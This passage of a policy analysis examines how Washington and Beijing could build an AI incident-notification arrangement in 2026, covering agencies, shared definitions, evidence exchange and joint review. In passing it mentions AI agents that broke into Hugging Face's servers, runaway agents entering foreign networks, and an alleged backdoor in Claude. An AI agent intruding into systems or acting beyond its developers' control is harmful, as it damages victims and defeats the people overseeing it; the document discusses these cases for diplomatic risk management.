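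A modest exchange addresses the worry about concessions, but not the fear of revealing too much. Washington has already kept chip controls out of its proposal for an alert system, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, defends the talks because they show Washington where Chinese AI is succeeding and failing. Chu also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chu's argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but Chinese officials can also read it, and it may make them more afraid of revealing too much.

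On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes the most developed public case for an incident arrangement. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) starts from the danger that a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Both governments share an interest in preventing this, since either could be wrongly accused. Xiao accuses Washington of asking for talks on shared risks while treating China's AI development as a threat, but concedes that Beijing has not publicly set out what it wants.

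### The disputes of 2026

The two governments spent much of 2026 accusing each other's AI companies. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, debate sharpened in Washington over whether Chinese firms had copied American models through distillation. Bessent suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry called such proposals double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao. In September, three American agencies formally accused Chinese firms of distilling American models.

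China made its own security accusation when its national vulnerability database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. The technology company Alibaba banned Claude from internal use. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, adds that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would let the United States monitor users. Meanwhile, the US State Department told its embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models.

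These disputes did not prevent the September agreement, but they would make warnings harder to believe. If China's vulnerability database reported a dangerous fault in an American model during a real emergency, officials in Washington would have to decide whether the warning was genuine or part of the dispute. Chinese officials would have the same problem with an American notice about a Chinese model. Xiao suggests that neither government should impose sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. That would help, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American curbs on AI chips were already testing the relationship by the Shenzhen meeting in November.

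### Agencies with expertise and agencies with authority

Even if both presidents wanted an arrangement, they would have trouble deciding who should run it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who can test advanced models are not the ones with power. The table draws mainly on that paper's account.

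| Task | United States | China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department's nuclear security agency for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other members of CnAISDA | CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with companies; CnAISDA is a network and does no testing itself |
| Cybersecurity and intelligence | The National Cyber Director, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the intelligence agency NSA | The internet regulator and the ministries of public security and state security | Their main work is defending networks, policing or spying, not assessing how a model behaves |
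| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry | The Geneva channel did not survive the change of US president; China's foreign ministry lacks technical staff and the rank to direct other agencies |
| Leading the current talks | Treasury | Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with the commerce ministry | Their main business is economic, and the Treasury has few people for AI |

CAISI would be the obvious US technical contact, but its position is unstable. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because of the head's earlier work for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing test results while the government carried out a new executive order. China's internet regulator seems a better contact than its foreign ministry. The regulator already reviews generative AI services and works with computer emergency teams, and it comes under a party commission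 that includes Cai Qi, President Xi's chief of staff, so a warning sent to it could reach Xi quickly.

Neither agency currently runs the talks. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place in September as part of the trade consultations, and that follow-up would continue there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Ng notes that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, the officials responsible for AI warnings would also be fighting over tariffs.

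Asia Society concludes that backing from the two leaders, without agencies to follow it up, "produces a channel rather than a process". A channel may be enough to pass on a simple warning, but the lack of a process would be a much bigger problem for anything that requires judging evidence.

### Shared definitions

Agreed terminology would save time in an emergency and give away no secrets. Chinese and American experts have already done some of the work. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, which produced three reports on AI terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). China's national cybersecurity standards committee has its own framework, revised in 2025, which grades AI risks and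 covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

A definition also determines what a government may later have to admit, so the two sides would argue over what it covers. Washington might want to count model theft as an incident, and then distillation as a form of theft, which Beijing would reject. China requires AI providers to report illegal content, which can include political speech, and Washington would be unlikely to accept a definition that counted such speech as an incident. A definition limited to serious physical harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, and systems that their developers can't control would avoid both problems.

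CAISI's parent agency, which writes technical standards, and the Chinese standards committee could draft this definition in a few months. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thinks arms control is the wrong framework for now and standards and guidelines are more realistic. Both governments could accept this step now, although a definition alone won't make either government contact the other.

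### Notifying the other side of one's own incidents

A government that reports its own incident can explain it before the other side concludes that it is under attack, and the other side gets time to protect its systems. Xiao proposes starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. This suits two governments that haven't decided which agency is in charge, because each can name a contact without reorganising first. MacCarthy and Schonander also suggest that the experts might promise to get in touch between meetings if something urgent happened.

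The main technical risk is that a notice reveals what a laboratory can do. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. If Hugging Face had been Chinese, Beijing would have learned from a detailed notice that this model existed and could break into a company's servers. Chinese laboratories would have the same worry. But the victim learns much about the attacker's abilities anyway, and the notice doesn't have to name the model. Trade secrets are a smaller concern, since a first warning doesn't have to include training details.

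Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the United States and China could begin by discussing incidents that are already public. Officials would learn little that they couldn't read in a press release, but they could practise exchanging information while the stakes were low.

Both governments will probably accept voluntary notification, and in principle they already have. They will use it mostly for incidents that the other side is likely to discover. A laboratory's AI agents in a foreign hospital's network will be found sooner or later, so explaining early has some benefit. If the agents left without causing visible damage, officials would be tempted to keep quiet. The two governments will probably exclude military incidents too. Sun Chenghao, one of Xiao's colleagues at Tsinghua, thinks that openness about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities will be difficult in the near term.

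### Whether a notice invites blame

Officials may also keep quiet because they expect to be punished for speaking up. Research on cyberattacks gives some idea of how the public would react, though it doesn't cover accidents.

In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to hypothetical cyberattacks. The experiment centers on an "uncertainty threshold", which is how sure people need to be of the culprit before they support economic, diplomatic or military action. A second survey experiment, *Responding to uncertainty*, compares cyberattacks with physical attacks. It argues that the risk of escalation depends less on the type of attack or the damage than on how covert the attack was. It also finds that the certainty and timing of attribution influence support for retaliation.

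A notice affects what people believe about whose system caused the harm and whether anyone intended it. If Beijing tells Washington within hours that a Chinese laboratory's AI agents have entered an American bank's systems, the Americans know sooner, and with more certainty, whose agents they were. That could increase support for retaliation if people treat it as proof of guilt, but the notice also gives them a reason to doubt that the harm was intended. People easily merge these two questions in an ordinary cyberattack, because someone chose to attack. The questions are separate when an AI agent causes harm by accident, and the notice helps only if the public understands that a Chinese system can attack without anyone in China ordering it to.

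Many people may not be open to that explanation. In *Fear over facts*, Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital and found that they interpreted the attack in ways that fitted what they already believed about cyber threats. The study covered only one attack in one country, but an American who already regards China as a "supervillain", Mast's word, might well take a Chinese admission of an accident as a cover story. Many Chinese people would presumably be just as sceptical of an American admission.

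Secrecy could make this worse. Schulzke argues in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* that difficulties with attribution are a problem for experts and also interfere with the public's understanding of security threats. Ryan Shandler, who worked on both the American experiment and the Israeli survey, said in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that authorities should be more open, because people imagine something much worse when they lack information. A confidential channel between governments does not inform the public. The two governments could agree in advance on a short public statement that they are in contact, that an AI system was involved, and that nobody yet knows whether anyone intended the harm.

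It is less clear that a private notice would restrain a leader who gains from accusing the other side. These experiments don't test that, and the historical cases are only loosely comparable. In 1999 the US government said openly that bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had been a mistake, and Chinese leaders still did not answer its calls. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack and was criticized, but it was dealing with another American company, and no president stood to gain from the dispute.

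A notice could still make a false accusation riskier. If Beijing had warned Washington at nine in the morning, the record could embarrass a president who claimed at noon that China was hiding the incident. This works only if the sender may reveal that it sent the notice. The rules could keep the technical contents confidential but allow either government to publish the times of a message and its reply. Even then, a leader could admit receiving the warning and call it a lie.

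Under the present arrangement, a government would report incidents to the officials most likely to penalise its companies. Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, has floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry, which helps run the Chinese side, controls the country's export restrictions. American pilots send their near-miss reports to NASA because NASA can't punish them. No office in either capital is that independent of its government, but CAISI and a Chinese technical body would come closer than two ministries in charge of trade. The governments could also promise not to use a notice as the sole basis for sanctions, though either could break the promise.

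### Answering the other side's questions

The right to ask would be most valuable to a victim that doesn't know whose system attacked it. It would also help a wrongly suspected government, which could answer before the other government officially accused it. In the hypothetical payment crisis, Beijing could ask whether the American company had suspended the account that was sending instructions.

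But asking a question can reveal a secret. For example, if Washington asked about a server that only its intelligence agencies could have observed, Beijing would learn that they were watching it. Each government would also suspect the other of inventing incidents in order to ask about its laboratories, and Chu's remark about exploiting vulnerabilities would do little to reassure Beijing. The questions would have to be narrow, such as whether a specific server address or account belonged to a laboratory in the other country.

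The American side might be unable to answer reliably, because CAISI can't demand a company's records and the company may not know yet, as OpenAI didn't at first. "We are still checking" therefore has to count as a proper answer. A false denial would be easier to give than to disprove but would carry some risk, because the victim might later find a matching credential, as Hugging Face did.

Criminal cases offer the easiest start. Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries' work against telephone and online fraud had produced good results. Police in the two countries already have reasons to ask each other about accounts and servers. Both governments could accept an arrangement that lets each ask narrow questions about suspected criminals or runaway AI agents, with no duty to answer.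 The answers would probably stop if either government suspected that the other's intelligence services were involved.

### Exchanging technical evidence

Technical evidence ranges from a single server name to a complete model, and the two governments would treat these very differently. They could exchange server names, times and stolen credentials without much loss. Edited activity logs would be more sensitive, because the AI agent's written reasoning in them could reveal how a laboratory trains its models or how to attack a particular system.

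Chinese access to the latest American models is out of the question for now. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls it "politically radioactive". Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use its Mythos model, and in June the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Mythos and a related model, Fable. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. An American investigator might therefore need legal advice before showing a Chinese colleague how such a model behaves.

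Chinese researchers have argued that they can't assess a system's safety without access to it. This is technically reasonable, but as Asia Society points out, people in Washington easily read it as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Americans can now download most Chinese models, but this advantage may not last. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Beijing could then refuse access on the same grounds as Washington, which would be fairer but would leave investigators with less to examine.

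Evidence could also be missing because some Chinese users reach American models indirectly. American AI companies officially do not serve Chinese users, but many Chinese researchers and company experts get access through foreign intermediaries, according to MacCarthy, and Chinese authorities have tolerated this. If one of these users set off an incident, the American company's records might point to the intermediary's country. The user would have a strong reason not to come forward, particularly after Beijing's instruction to remove Claude.

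The two governments could accept a short list of incident details to exchange, agreed in advance and sent case by case. Incident response teams should handle the exchange, with company engineers on call. The governments might also share full logs in the rare case where both countries were victims and neither suspected the other. Neither government is likely to hand over model weights.

### Reviewing an incident together

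A review after the emergency could help both governments prevent the next one. Xiao suggests a technical working group that would meet regularly to discuss subjects including incident reporting and risk classification. The group would need researchers from laboratories and universities, since officials on both sides lack the expertise. Many of those researchers have reason to worry that speaking honestly about technical matters could make later travel harder or cause trouble for their employers, so Xiao wants protection for them and suggests meeting online or in third countries.

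Both governments also face institutional obstacles. Asia Society found that CAISI and other US officials had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even when both attended the same conferences. Each government would also fear that the review would publicly find it at fault.

A less threatening version would follow what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls a "parallel" approach, in which neither side's actions depend on the other's. Each government would write its own account of an incident, and the experts would then compare the two and list the differences. The Hugging Face attack would make a good first case. It is connected to both countries, because the failure was American and the victim used a Chinese model to investigate it. Neither country would have to reveal much, because the companies and outside investigators have already published most of the facts.

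Both governments could probably accept this arrangement within a year or two, the same period in which Asia Society expects a broader set of arrangements to emerge. They are much less likely to accept a review of an incident in which they had accused each other. If each side chose which records to bring, such a review would have the same weakness as the search for the origins of COVID-19.

### A neutral investigator with access to companies

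A neutral investigator could clear a wrongly accused government with a finding that others might believe, which the government can't provide for itself. The investigator could also embarrass either government and see its companies' most valuable secrets. Washington rejects international control over AI, and MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour cooperation, want any wider forum to remain "rigidly non-regulatory". Beijing supports international institutions more readily, but it rejected the WHO's plan to audit laboratories in Wuhan. A standing body with a right to enter laboratories in San Francisco and Hangzhou has no realistic prospect of being accepted at present.

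MacCarthy's own proposal comes closest to a substitute. A neutral standards body would set safety tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would check models before release. These checks could give investigators a record of how a model behaved before an incident. But MacCarthy also suggests that American platforms could require Chinese open models to pass US certification, and that China might "piggy-back" on the American system, an arrangement Beijing would be unlikely to regard as neutral.

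The two governments might accept an outside panel for a single incident, as Britain and Russia did after the Dogger Bank shooting. They would be most likely to agree if the incident harmed both countries and seemed to come from neither government, for example if a criminal group had released an agent it could no longer stop. Each side could choose some of the experts, and the two could agree on a chair from a third country. The companies would show the panel the relevant records on company premises, and the panel would report on what the system did and leave others to decide who should pay.
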